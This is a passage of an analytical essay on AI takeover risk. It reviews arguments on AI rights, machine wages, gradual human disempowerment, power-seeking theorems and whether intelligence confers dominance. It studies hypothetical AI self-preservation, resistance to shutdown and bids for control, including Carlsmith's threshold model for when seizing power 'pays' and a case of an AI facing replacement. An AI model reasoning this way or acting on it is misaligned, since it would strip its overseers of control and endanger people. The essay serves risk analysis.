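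They conclude that rights would usually reduce the danger, because without rights war is almost certain and the worst that rights could do is delay it. But humans might have no chance in a later war. The argument also assumes that war is the default. If humans could control a moderately powerful AI without giving it rights, or if it did not mind being replaced, giving it property might create a new danger. The forum essay *From Conflict to Coexistence* observes that almost no one else has formally modelled humans and such AIs as opponents, so these assumptions have had little scrutiny.

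### Whether the machines would form one side

The model has only two players, although the world has billions of people and may have many AI systems. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first system of this kind would act as a single player, even if it made millions of copies of itself. The copies could have identical goals and coordinate, and investors might lose interest in building rival systems. But Salib and Goldstein also note that two hostile groups of people could each build an AI to serve that group's interests, and the AIs would then conflict with each other.

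Copies of one system might also come into conflict. Two copies that each have the goal of making their own user rich may compete for the same customer.

Divisions among machines could protect the makers. One machine might warn them about another's plans, or defend them because it needed their help. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence in the nineteenth century partly because Britain and France both preferred a buffer between their empires, though it had to give up a good deal of territory.

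But rivals can settle their differences at the expense of someone weaker. In 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming land in Africa, and they invited no African ruler. Machines might reach such agreements more easily with one another than with people, especially if they could inspect each other's code. Differences between the machines' aims would therefore protect humans only if at least one strong machine, or group of machines, also had a reason to keep humans alive and independent.

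### Comparative advantage and its limit

Even if machines become better than people at everything, people may still have something to sell. The standard argument for this relies on *comparative advantage*, which economists use to explain trade between countries that differ in productivity. A party has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other things to make it than its trading partner does, even if the party is worse at making everything.

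Suppose a machine can make either 1,000 units of product A or 100 units of product B in an hour, while a human can make only one unit of either. The machine gives up 10 A for each B it makes, and the human gives up 1 A. If they trade at 5 A per B, the human can make one B and exchange it for 5 A instead of making 1 A herself. The machine gets a B for 5 A instead of giving up 10 A to make it. Both gain at any exchange rate between 1 and 10 A per B.

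Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers better than any human, but that would take time away from finding primes. It might do better to have people do the maintenance, perhaps in exchange for a vaccine formula. A more capable AI would lose more primes for each minute of maintenance, so it might offer people more.

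All this assumes that the machine's time is scarce. Suppose instead that anyone can copy it freely, and that each copy uses 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity an hour and makes 100 B an hour. Each B then takes 0.01 kWh, and no one has a reason to pay a human more than that to make one. A human who makes one B an hour therefore earns at most 0.01 kWh an hour, or 10 watts. A human body needs about 100 watts, roughly what a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day provides.

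The human still gains from trade in this example. A unit of A is now worth 0.001 kWh, so a B trades for 10 A, the highest price in the original range. If she made A instead, she would earn 1 watt. She has the best job available and gets the best possible price for her work, yet she can buy only a tenth of the food she needs. Comparative advantage ensures that both parties can gain from trade, but not that a person can live on her share.

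Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit. If energy constrains the AI, they write, it has a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and let people starve. They are more hopeful about a shortage of computer chips, because people don't need advanced chips to survive. In the example, a shortage of chips would make an hour of machine time cost more than the electricity it used. The table shows what the human could earn at different costs.

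| Cost of one hour of machine time | Most that anyone would pay for one B | Human's earnings from making B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kWh | 0.01 kWh | 10 watts |
| 5 kWh | 0.05 kWh | 50 watts |
| 10 kWh | 0.10 kWh | 100 watts |
| 50 kWh | 0.50 kWh | 500 watts |

She can feed herself once machine time costs ten times as much as the electricity it uses, though she would also need money for housing and other needs. But expensive machine time gives companies and machines a reason to make more chips, which would bring the price down. Better machines could also lower her wage. If each one made 1,000 B an hour instead of 100, machine time would have to cost 100 kWh an hour before she could feed herself.

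Salib and Goldstein hope that people could find new kinds of work, or keep up with machines by connecting their brains to computers. Machines might also prefer that people do certain jobs, as some customers prefer a handmade table. People who owned land or power stations could live on the income from them, even if wages fell. But they would depend on the machines to respect their property, and machines that no longer needed to trade with them would have less reason to respect it.

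### Whether slight concern would be enough

A superintelligence might choose to support people who could not earn a living. The Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's output, so a superintelligence with the resources of the whole solar system could keep people alive while giving up very little. Yudkowsky argues against this hope in his 2024 essay *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*.

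Yudkowsky compares the superintelligence to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The Earth receives a share of the Sun's light equivalent to about $77 of that fortune, but Arnault will not send $77 to everyone who asks. Rich people can find other uses for even small sums, and Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to find other uses for the sunlight too. He argues that trade wouldn't solve the problem because people would have to offer the machine more than it could produce with that sunlight.

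Christiano is more hopeful. In online discussions with Soares, he has argued that an AI might well care slightly about the wishes of weaker beings that already exist, as many humans do, and that sparing them might take only a trillionth of its resources. In April 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%. So he thought a takeover was about as likely to leave most people alive as to kill them, though the survivors would have lost control of their future.

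The comparison with Arnault overlooks the difference between refusing a gift and killing someone. He may not give $77 to a stranger, but he would presumably give up $77 to avoid killing one. An AI that took the Earth's sunlight would be killing people. Yudkowsky can reply that Arnault has human scruples and that nobody knows whether the AI would have any.

Soares also doubts that an AI with slight concern for people would care about the right thing. It might spend its trillionth of resources on something it liked better, just as people who like dogs have bred pugs rather than preserving wolves. Christiano's hope requires the AI to care about what existing people want, which is more specific than caring about something that resembles them. It also requires that the AI's other aims not override a small concern, because an AI that always values more resources may sacrifice people for even a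 slight gain.

Sparing people would be hardest for an AI early on. An AI that already used most of the Sun's energy could avoid one small planet fairly easily, but one still confined to the Earth would have to build around billions of people, some of whom might try to switch it off. If the AI cared only slightly about people, that might not be enough to protect them at first, even if it would be later.

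### Losing influence without a fight

Humans might not stay in charge even if they live at peace with AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system trying to seize power. They also think that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Voting, strikes and consumer choices help, but they think it matters more that these institutions can't function without human work, though this is less visible. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to be paid, and because she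 has been paid for her own work.

If AI did most of that work, much less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push companies and governments in this direction even if their leaders disliked it, and Hendrycks makes the same argument about companies. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would make it harder to do without AI later.

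They distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may remain rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. The worker who earns 10 watts is in that position. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from widespread AI use to lost jobs and people who cannot afford to survive. It suggests that much of the protection would have to come from managing how AI enters society and meeting people's needs.

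Humans could also lose control without any machine gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a city's residents would lose some control if automated systems disrupted their food supply, even with no AI directing events.

The obvious reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026) develops this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also react against what they fear. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to make them powerless might organise against it long before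 it could.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to resist, but with difficulty. For example, people might use the state to protect their jobs, while AI companies used their growing profits to influence the state and public opinion. Jedlička is right that this doesn't make the outcome inevitable. Campaigners have often won against richer opponents, and workers would have a strong reason to act while employers still needed them. But he also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict. If he is right, a quiet, steady decline in human influence is less likely, though people might still lose their influence through the conflict.

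Another reply is that people don't need to work to have power. Pensioners have a lot of influence in many democracies because they vote. Countries that live on oil give a rough idea of what might happen if a whole population were in that position. Several of their governments tax citizens lightly and allow them little say, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government has another source of money. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police, army and tax offices. If machines did those jobs too, a government would need far fewer people's cooperation to ignore an election.

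## Whether ordinary goals lead to power-seeking without aggression

In the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose their influence even though no machine tries to take it. The structural case instead predicts that a capable machine would directly seek power, whatever its temperament, because power helps with almost any goal. If that followed from logic alone, it would not matter whether machines had a primate's drives, and careful makers would be in nearly as much danger as careless ones.

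### Means that suit most goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence*, calling it *instrumental convergence*. He argues that many intelligent agents are likely to try to survive, keep their present goals, think better, improve their technology and gain more resources, because each of these would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of goals and situations.

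One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more digits if it stays on, and more still if it has more computers. If someone changed its goal to composing music, it would calculate fewer, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It might also have a reason to get rid of people, who could interfere with it and whose bodies contain material it could use. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow explains that Bostrom is cautious about predicting what a superintelligence would want, because he thinks any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, but is much more confident about how it would pursue its goal.

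### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives part of this argument a mathematical form. LeCun, Zador and Pinker had attributed the worry that AI would seek power to anthropomorphism, so the paper examines whether the worry still applies when the agent is only a rule for collecting rewards.

Their model is a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, actions that move an agent from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An *optimal policy* is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. A number between 0 and 1, γ (gamma), sets how much later rewards count. At 0, only the next step's reward counts, and near 1, later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

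Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A person in handcuffs has little power in this sense, because handcuffs get in the way of most things that anyone might want to do. The formula is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V\*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer influence. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

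Suppose an agent has two choices. One turns it off for good. The other leads to a hallway with three rooms, and the agent can stay forever in whichever room it chooses. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so let the rewards for the four end states be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The off state then has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three.

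A patient agent would go on to the hallway unless switching off had the highest reward of the four end states. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going on is best for three quarters of reward functions. This share would be the same for any continuous distribution, whereas the power of 3/4 is particular to this one. With n rooms instead of three, the share is n/(n + 1), which is 99% for 99 rooms.

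The theorem doesn't depend on random rewards. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states. For example, rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 can go to the four end states in 24 different orders, and 18 of these put the 4 somewhere other than the off state. Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of long-run options contains a copy of another, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller. An agent that is off has no further options, so agents that maximise their average reward over the long run tend to avoid being turned off.

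In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, if a ghost catches the player, the game stays forever in one "game over" state, but a player who escapes can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

The proof covers optimal agents that can observe all of a world with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense. They say they do not yet understand when such power-seeking would disempower others.

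### Whether trained goals resemble shuffled ones

An agent that chose among the four end states by rolling a four-sided die would also go on three times out of four, without seeking power. The share by itself reflects only how many end states lie in each direction. A goal-directed agent differs because it would give something up to reach the end state it prefers. In the example with random numbers, agents that prefer the hallway would gain 0.4 from it on average, so many of them would resist the off switch if they lost less than that by resisting.

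The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned what such counting shows about a real machine. He raised five challenges to theorems of this type in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and returned to the subject in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

There he imagines designers replacing the single off state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave and can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had ten states, the hallway still had three rooms, and all thirteen rewards were independent random numbers, Dreamland would be best for 10/13 of reward functions, or about 77%. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland.

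If that were right, makers could solve the problem by telling machines about Dreamland. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the other answer, that a sophisticated agent would notice that the ten states are nearly the same and value them nearly equally. But then the number of states is also weak evidence of whether the agent would resist being switched off. A defender of the theorem can reply that the things a machine could do while running differ in ways that matter to many goals, while different ways of counting sheep do not. This reply is sensible, but it relies on a claim about which goals machines are likely to have, and the theorem was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

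Thorstad's other main objection is that a shuffled goal may not be one the agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. If he also considers blackmailing or murdering her, there are many more ways to shuffle the numbers, and most of them favour a crime. But the number of crimes he can think of barely affects how likely he was to grow up a criminal, because his parents did not assign his values by shuffling. Developers do not assign a machine's goals that way either.

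This is a strong objection to reading the theorem's "most" as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Even though training doesn't choose goals at random, it can produce one the designers didn't intend, as it did in the maze system that learned to follow green arrows.

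Thorstad grants that such failures happen, and mentions a program that was supposed to open chests with keys but collected keys instead. He doubts that failures this simple are a guide to systems trained on vast amounts of human writing. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad described this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already dated by then, and it refused on the grounds that the purpose of a cure was to save lives and reduce suffering.

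That answer makes it less likely that a machine would take an instruction too literally. But understanding what people want is poor evidence of wanting to help them, as with Carlsmith's con man. Experiments in which a model could gain from behaving badly provide better evidence.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a position between the two sides. He defends the claim that power is useful for most goals, but does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. For all he has shown, he says, they may turn out to be benign. But he also notes that the exact share of power-seeking goals is in a sense unimportant, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. A critic therefore has to argue that training makes dangerous goals rare,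 and Thorstad gives reasons to hope for this without establishing it.

### Whether real systems plan like this

No AI system finds the optimal policy for anything as complicated as the real world, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that are far from optimal, as long as they are *retargetable*, which means that a different goal would lead them to different outcomes. Suppose the agent at the fork considers only two of the four end states, chosen at random, and picks the better one. It has a 1/2 chance of considering the off state and, if it does, a 1/2 chance of preferring it, so it still goes on three quarters of the time.

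A more serious difficulty is that a trained system may not aim for reward at all, just as a child who learns to read because a teacher hands out stickers may keep reading without wanting stickers. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". He has since come to think that the original paper was wrong to treat reward as what a trained agent pursues, and that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about AI.

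It is unusual for a researcher to reject the framing of his own best-known result, and Turner's doing so should lower confidence that the theorem describes the systems companies are training. He still thinks, though, that the later work is informative about any system that makes decisions based on what it expects to happen and how much it values those outcomes. How far trained systems work this way is still an open question.

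Boudry thinks a machine's goals need not lead it to resist being shut down. His essay for Human Progress discusses HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. He thinks people who expect real machines to behave like HAL are again projecting the traits of evolved animals onto them. A chess program will not resist if someone unplugs it one move before it wins, because its goal exists only within the game.

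The chess program is a counterexample to the claim that any system with a goal will protect itself. It has no information about the computer it runs on or the fact that someone could unplug it. For instrumental convergence to apply, a system must have information about how it could be shut down, be able to do something about it, and have goals that depend on what happens afterward. Companies are trying to build agents that meet all of these conditions, because an agent that runs a factory has to account for power cuts and plan for next month.

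Boudry advises giving such agents goals that apply only while they are running and are always subject to further instructions. But a machine that earns a point for every hour it runs well would still have a reason to keep running, because it earns more points the longer it runs, even though nothing counts once it is off. It would have no such reason if its goal were only to do each hour's work well, however many hours it ran. Boudry also suggests setting the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. That would work if the machine expected the rule to be applied, but a machine that could resist unnoticed might expect to keep its reward. All these proposals also assume that makers can give a machine a particular goal, which they find hard to do.

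### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Bostrom argues that because resources would be useful to an agent, the agent will probably pursue them. Gallow objects that this does not follow. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he would probably fail and doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. A machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way, since that would delay the milk.

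Gallow argues that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that a superintelligence would find the downsides of any action small is assuming something about its desires. This is right about some downsides, such as having to lie, which only matters to an agent that dislikes lying. It seems less convincing about others, such as the time a task takes, because a machine that works a thousand times faster spends less time on any given task, whatever it wants.

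Gallow then considers a machine whose desires really are random. He finds that it would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. At the fork in the example, surviving gives the machine more options, but surviving only in storage, with nothing to do, would not. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

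Thorstad also asks how far machines would go to gain power. Most people want money and work for it, but few would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many machines would want power badly enough to disempower everyone else for good, not just that they would find some power useful.

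Gaining power in Turner's sense need not reduce anyone else's. A machine whose goal is to save whales seeks this kind of power when it learns to navigate. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one friend could have that power only if the others lacked it. The same would be true of a misaligned machine and its makers whenever they both needed the same thing.

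Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries*, or sets of chances over possible outcomes, that it can bring about. This lets him support some of Bostrom's list without relying on rewards or shuffling. An agent that no longer exists can bring about only one lottery. If it survived, it could bring about much the same lottery by doing nothing, and usually many others too. Free information can't hurt a rational agent, because the agent can always ignore it.

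But he also proves that no ranking of every situation by power could reliably predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. In his proof, an agent chooses between two abilities that affect the chances of four possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. The table shows what these abilities are worth to two agents.

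| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Raising one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the second mainly wants a better chance of the one good outcome. No ranking of the two abilities by power would predict both choices. Most real decisions involve such trade-offs, so knowing that an agent likes power often doesn't help much to predict what it will do.

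The exception is nearly absolute power. The ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be worth almost 1 to both agents in the table. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is a much better guide to agents that have a good chance of complete control than to agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power. For them, seeking more power is risky and may mean giving up a quiet private life.

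### When a bid for control would pay

Carlsmith now says that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. In a later essay, he sets out the conditions an AI would have to meet before it tried to take power. It must make plans, stick to them, and consider taking power. It must also care about results far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and then use it. For example, an AI that has to finish a coding task within ten minutes may have no use for stolen computers. Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet these conditions, or come close.

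He is much less sure that the attempt would be worthwhile by the AI's own standards. He gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with about a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she would enjoy the money if she had to live abroad under a false name, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to stay out of prison. She may decide against the theft even if she has an excellent use for the money.

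The same reasoning can be put in numbers. Let S be the value of success to a machine, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means. Let F be the value of failure, B the value of its best peaceful option, and p its chance of success. As long as it prefers success to failure, a bid for control pays when

pS + (1 − p)F > B, or p > (B − F)/(S − F).

If seizing control is worth 1 to the machine, a failed attempt 0 and the best peaceful option 0.9, an attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above 90%. At 80%, the attempt is worth 0.8 on average, so the machine does better to leave its makers in charge. It would still take control if someone offered it without risk. The table shows how the threshold changes with the machine's circumstances.

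| The machine's circumstances | Success (S) | Failure (F) | Best peaceful option (B) | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is fairly content | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 90% |
| It already has nearly all it wants | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 99% |
| Its makers are about to replace it | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| It is fairly content and dreads failure | 1 | −4 | 0.9 | 98% |
| It is fairly content and slightly dislikes the means | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9 | 95% |
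| It is fairly content and strongly dislikes the means | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | No chance is high enough |

Makers can influence most of these numbers. They can use security to make the machine less likely to succeed and worse off if it fails, which Carlsmith calls controlling its options. They can also try to train the machine to be content and to dislike lying and violence, which he calls controlling its motivations. Societies reduce crime in both ways, by locking doors and by teaching children that stealing is wrong, and neither has to be perfect. The third row shows why Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems something to lose.

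Whether a machine would seek power depends heavily on how much it values additional resources. Suppose it can peacefully use 1% of the world's resources, would get all of them by taking over, and would get none if it tried and failed. If it values every unit equally, like the machine that counts paper clips, the peaceful option is worth 1% as much as a successful takeover, so it should try to take over if its chance of success is above 1%. If value rises with the square root of its resources, the peaceful option is worth 10% as much, and the chance must be above 10%. If it can use only 1% of the resources, it has nothing to gain from taking over, even if it is certain to succeed.

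Even an easily satisfied machine may want to be sure of keeping what it has. Suppose it needs only its 1%, but thinks there is a 5% chance that people will take it away. If it stays peaceful, it expects a 95% chance of keeping its share. If control would make that share 99.9% safe, trying to take control becomes the better option once the chance of success exceeds about 95%. Modest goals therefore greatly reduce the temptation to seek control, but they don't remove it unless the machine also trusts its makers or is willing to accept some risk.

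A wider gap in capability raises p, and a wide enough gap removes most of the protection shown in the table. Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith observes that a machine that could take over very easily and in many ways would hardly need to think about failure. It could also avoid most of the means it disliked. For example, if it objected to killing people, it might persuade or pay them instead. At a 99.9% chance of success, even the machine in the second row of the table, which already has nearly all it wants, would do better to take control.

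A machine that objects to people losing control of their future would be reluctant to take power even if it were so much more capable than people that it could do so easily. Every route to power would lead to the outcome it objects to, so success would be worth little to it. A machine that objects to lying, by contrast, could still look for an honest route to power. Training a machine to have the first objection would be demanding, because the objection would have to outweigh everything the machine could do with the world.

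A threshold of 90% also gives makers less security than it may appear to. A machine with a 50% chance of success today can behave well for now if it expects a 95% chance in two years, as Ngo feared. A machine might also overestimate its chances and make an attempt that was almost certain to fail, which would do some damage but might warn its makers in time.

The argument for power-seeking is therefore strongest for a machine that could take over almost at will. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligence could do this if capability rose very fast. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and developers could use them to look for security flaws and watch the new machine. But if those systems joined the new machine, both it and they would be more likely to succeed.

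## Whether intelligence is what gives one species power over another

No one has built a machine that could take over almost at will, so the belief that enough intelligence would make this possible rests largely on what humans have done to other animals. Among other animals, intelligence seems to bring little power. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, as AI Impacts points out, but they don't dominate moths in any obvious sense. Chimpanzees, as Carlsmith observed, never controlled what happened to mice. Crows and dolphins are also clever, but neither controls where other species live.

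These cases refute the rule that the cleverer of two species always controls the other. A defender of the gorilla comparison can reply that intelligence brings power only above a threshold, which humans have crossed and elephants haven't. That is plausible, since an animal that can't build a trap or a fence has few ways to use its cleverness against a mouse. But if the threshold is something like language, humans and advanced AI systems are both above it. The animal record doesn't show what happens when both parties have crossed the threshold, even if one is much more intelligent.

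In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) doubts that general intelligence even helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000. The animals that survived the asteroid strike 66 million years ago tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water. Klotz adds that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that has given a species the means to destroy itself, in the form of nuclear weapons.

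The comparison with horseshoe crabs is a little unfair, because it compares a whole lineage with a single species. A lineage can also last a long time without having much power. Companies catch hundreds of thousands of horseshoe crabs every year and drain some of their blood to test medicines for contamination. Klotz also cites a finding that larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because they have long pregnancies and small litters. But much of that risk now comes from people, so the finding partly shows how vulnerable fairly intelligent, slow-breeding animals are to a more intelligent species that wants their land.

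### Culture and cooperation

In 1845 Sir John Franklin led two well-equipped ships into the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men aboard died. Inuit families had lived in the region for generations. Franklin's men were presumably no less intelligent, but nobody had taught them to hunt seals through the ice or make the right clothes. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post about AI, uses the deaths of Arctic explorers to argue that people can do very little that they haven't learned from others. A human who had learned nothing from others might do worse in a forest than a chimpanzee, which is stronger and can live on raw food.

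The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed this account of human success in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). People copy what earlier generations discovered and occasionally improve it, so that over centuries a group acquires tools and habits that no member could have invented alone. He illustrates the advantage with two imaginary populations. A Genius has a 10% chance of inventing some useful thing in a lifetime but only one friend to learn from. A Butterfly has a 0.1% chance but ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention manages to copy it half the time. Let p be the chance of inventing it alone, n the number of friends, and q the share of people who have the invention in the long run. Then

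q = p + (1 − p)[1 − (1 − q/2)ⁿ].

The part in square brackets is the chance of learning the invention from at least one friend. Solving for q gives 18% for the Geniuses and 99.9% for the Butterflies. If the Butterflies had only one friend each, 0.2% of them would have the invention. In this model, giving each Butterfly nine more friends spreads the invention far more than making them a hundred times as inventive.

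Some evidence fits the model. *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Ten societies are a small sample, and big islands differ from small ones in other ways. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann and colleagues, 2007) gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as learning by watching, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about 35%.

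But an animal can benefit from culture only if its brain can absorb it. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua never learned to speak, but the boy started imitating her food calls. *Limits to Learning* therefore goes too far in claiming that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none". Ngo's more balanced explanation is that humans have bigger brains, have many small adaptations for cultural learning (such as infants' attention to language), and grow up surrounded by culture. He doubts that human and chimpanzee brains work in fundamentally different ways, because they are so similar and diverged so recently.

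The cultural account weakens the idea that a single brilliant mind could dominate the world, but it is less reassuring about machines in general. *AGI safety from first principles* already attributes human control to complex societies and advanced technology, which intelligence makes possible. AI systems can read what humans have written, and a copy of a trained system starts out with everything the original learned. In Henrich's model, this would mean that a friend who has the invention passes it on every time instead of half the time. A thousand Butterflies make the invention about once per lifetime, and a thousand Geniuses about a hundred times. Machines as inventive as Geniuses that could also share freely would have both advantages. However, the two may compete for computing power. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay by Ngo, suggests that developers may have to choose between making each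 system more intelligent and running more copies that learn to cooperate.

*Limits to Learning* replies that machines would still lack experience. The Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human play in days because it could play against itself as often as needed, and no comparable simulation exists for taking over the world. A machine would have to learn by trying and failing in the real world, where people would notice. This is a good objection to scenarios in which a secret plan has to work at the first attempt, but it is weaker if machines gain their experience openly, by running shipping companies or drafting laws for paying clients.

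Differences in culture can also give one group power over another, even when their brains are the same. In 1835 about 900 Māori sailed to the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, where some 1,700 Moriori lived. Both peoples had the same Polynesian ancestors, but the Māori brought guns and the Moriori had a tradition of settling disputes without killing. The invaders killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only about 100 Moriori were left. If human power comes mostly from tools and organisation, makers could lose control to machines with better tools and organisation, whether or not they had a deeper kind of intelligence.

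### What happened to other animals

As humans spread across the world, many large mammals disappeared. *Late Quaternary Extinctions* (Koch and Barnosky, 2006) reviews the losses among mammals heavier than 44 kilograms, counted by genus, a group of closely related species. Australia lost about 88% of these genera, South America 83%, North America 72%, Eurasia 35% and Africa 21%. African mammals may have fared best because they had evolved alongside human hunters and learned to avoid them.

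Researchers still argue about how much of this was due to climate. Many of the American extinctions happened near the end of the last ice age, when temperatures were changing quickly. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) used radiocarbon dates to estimate how the numbers of people and large animals changed in North America, and found that the animals' decline tracked temperature rather than human population. These dates are only a rough guide to numbers, since more bones survive in some places and periods than in others.

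Climate alone doesn't easily explain the extinctions, because many of the same animals had survived earlier warm periods. It also doesn't explain the extinctions on islands. Ground sloths survived in the Caribbean for thousands of years after their mainland relatives had died out, and disappeared around the time people arrived. New Zealand's moa, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kilograms, died out within about two centuries of human settlement, with no great change in climate. Humans were probably the decisive cause on many islands, but how much they contributed in Australia and the mainland Americas is less certain.

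The hunters killed animals for food and were indifferent to the future of the species, if they could imagine it ending at all. They needn't even have known that it was disappearing. Suppose that each year they killed enough animals to shrink a herd by 0.5%. The herd would be about 14% smaller after thirty years, which people might blame on bad luck, and more than 99% smaller after a thousand.

Tasmanians were hostile to the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator that farmers blamed for killing their sheep. Between 1888 and 1909, Tasmania's government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936.

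People have been equally hostile to rats, with much less success. A campaign that cleared rats from the island of South Georgia ended in 2018, after helicopters dropped hundreds of tonnes of poisoned bait. No one has cleared rats from a large city. Mosquitoes still spread malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 people a year. People have eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox in humans and rinderpest in cattle. Klotz cites an estimate that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, more than a thousand times as much as all humans do.

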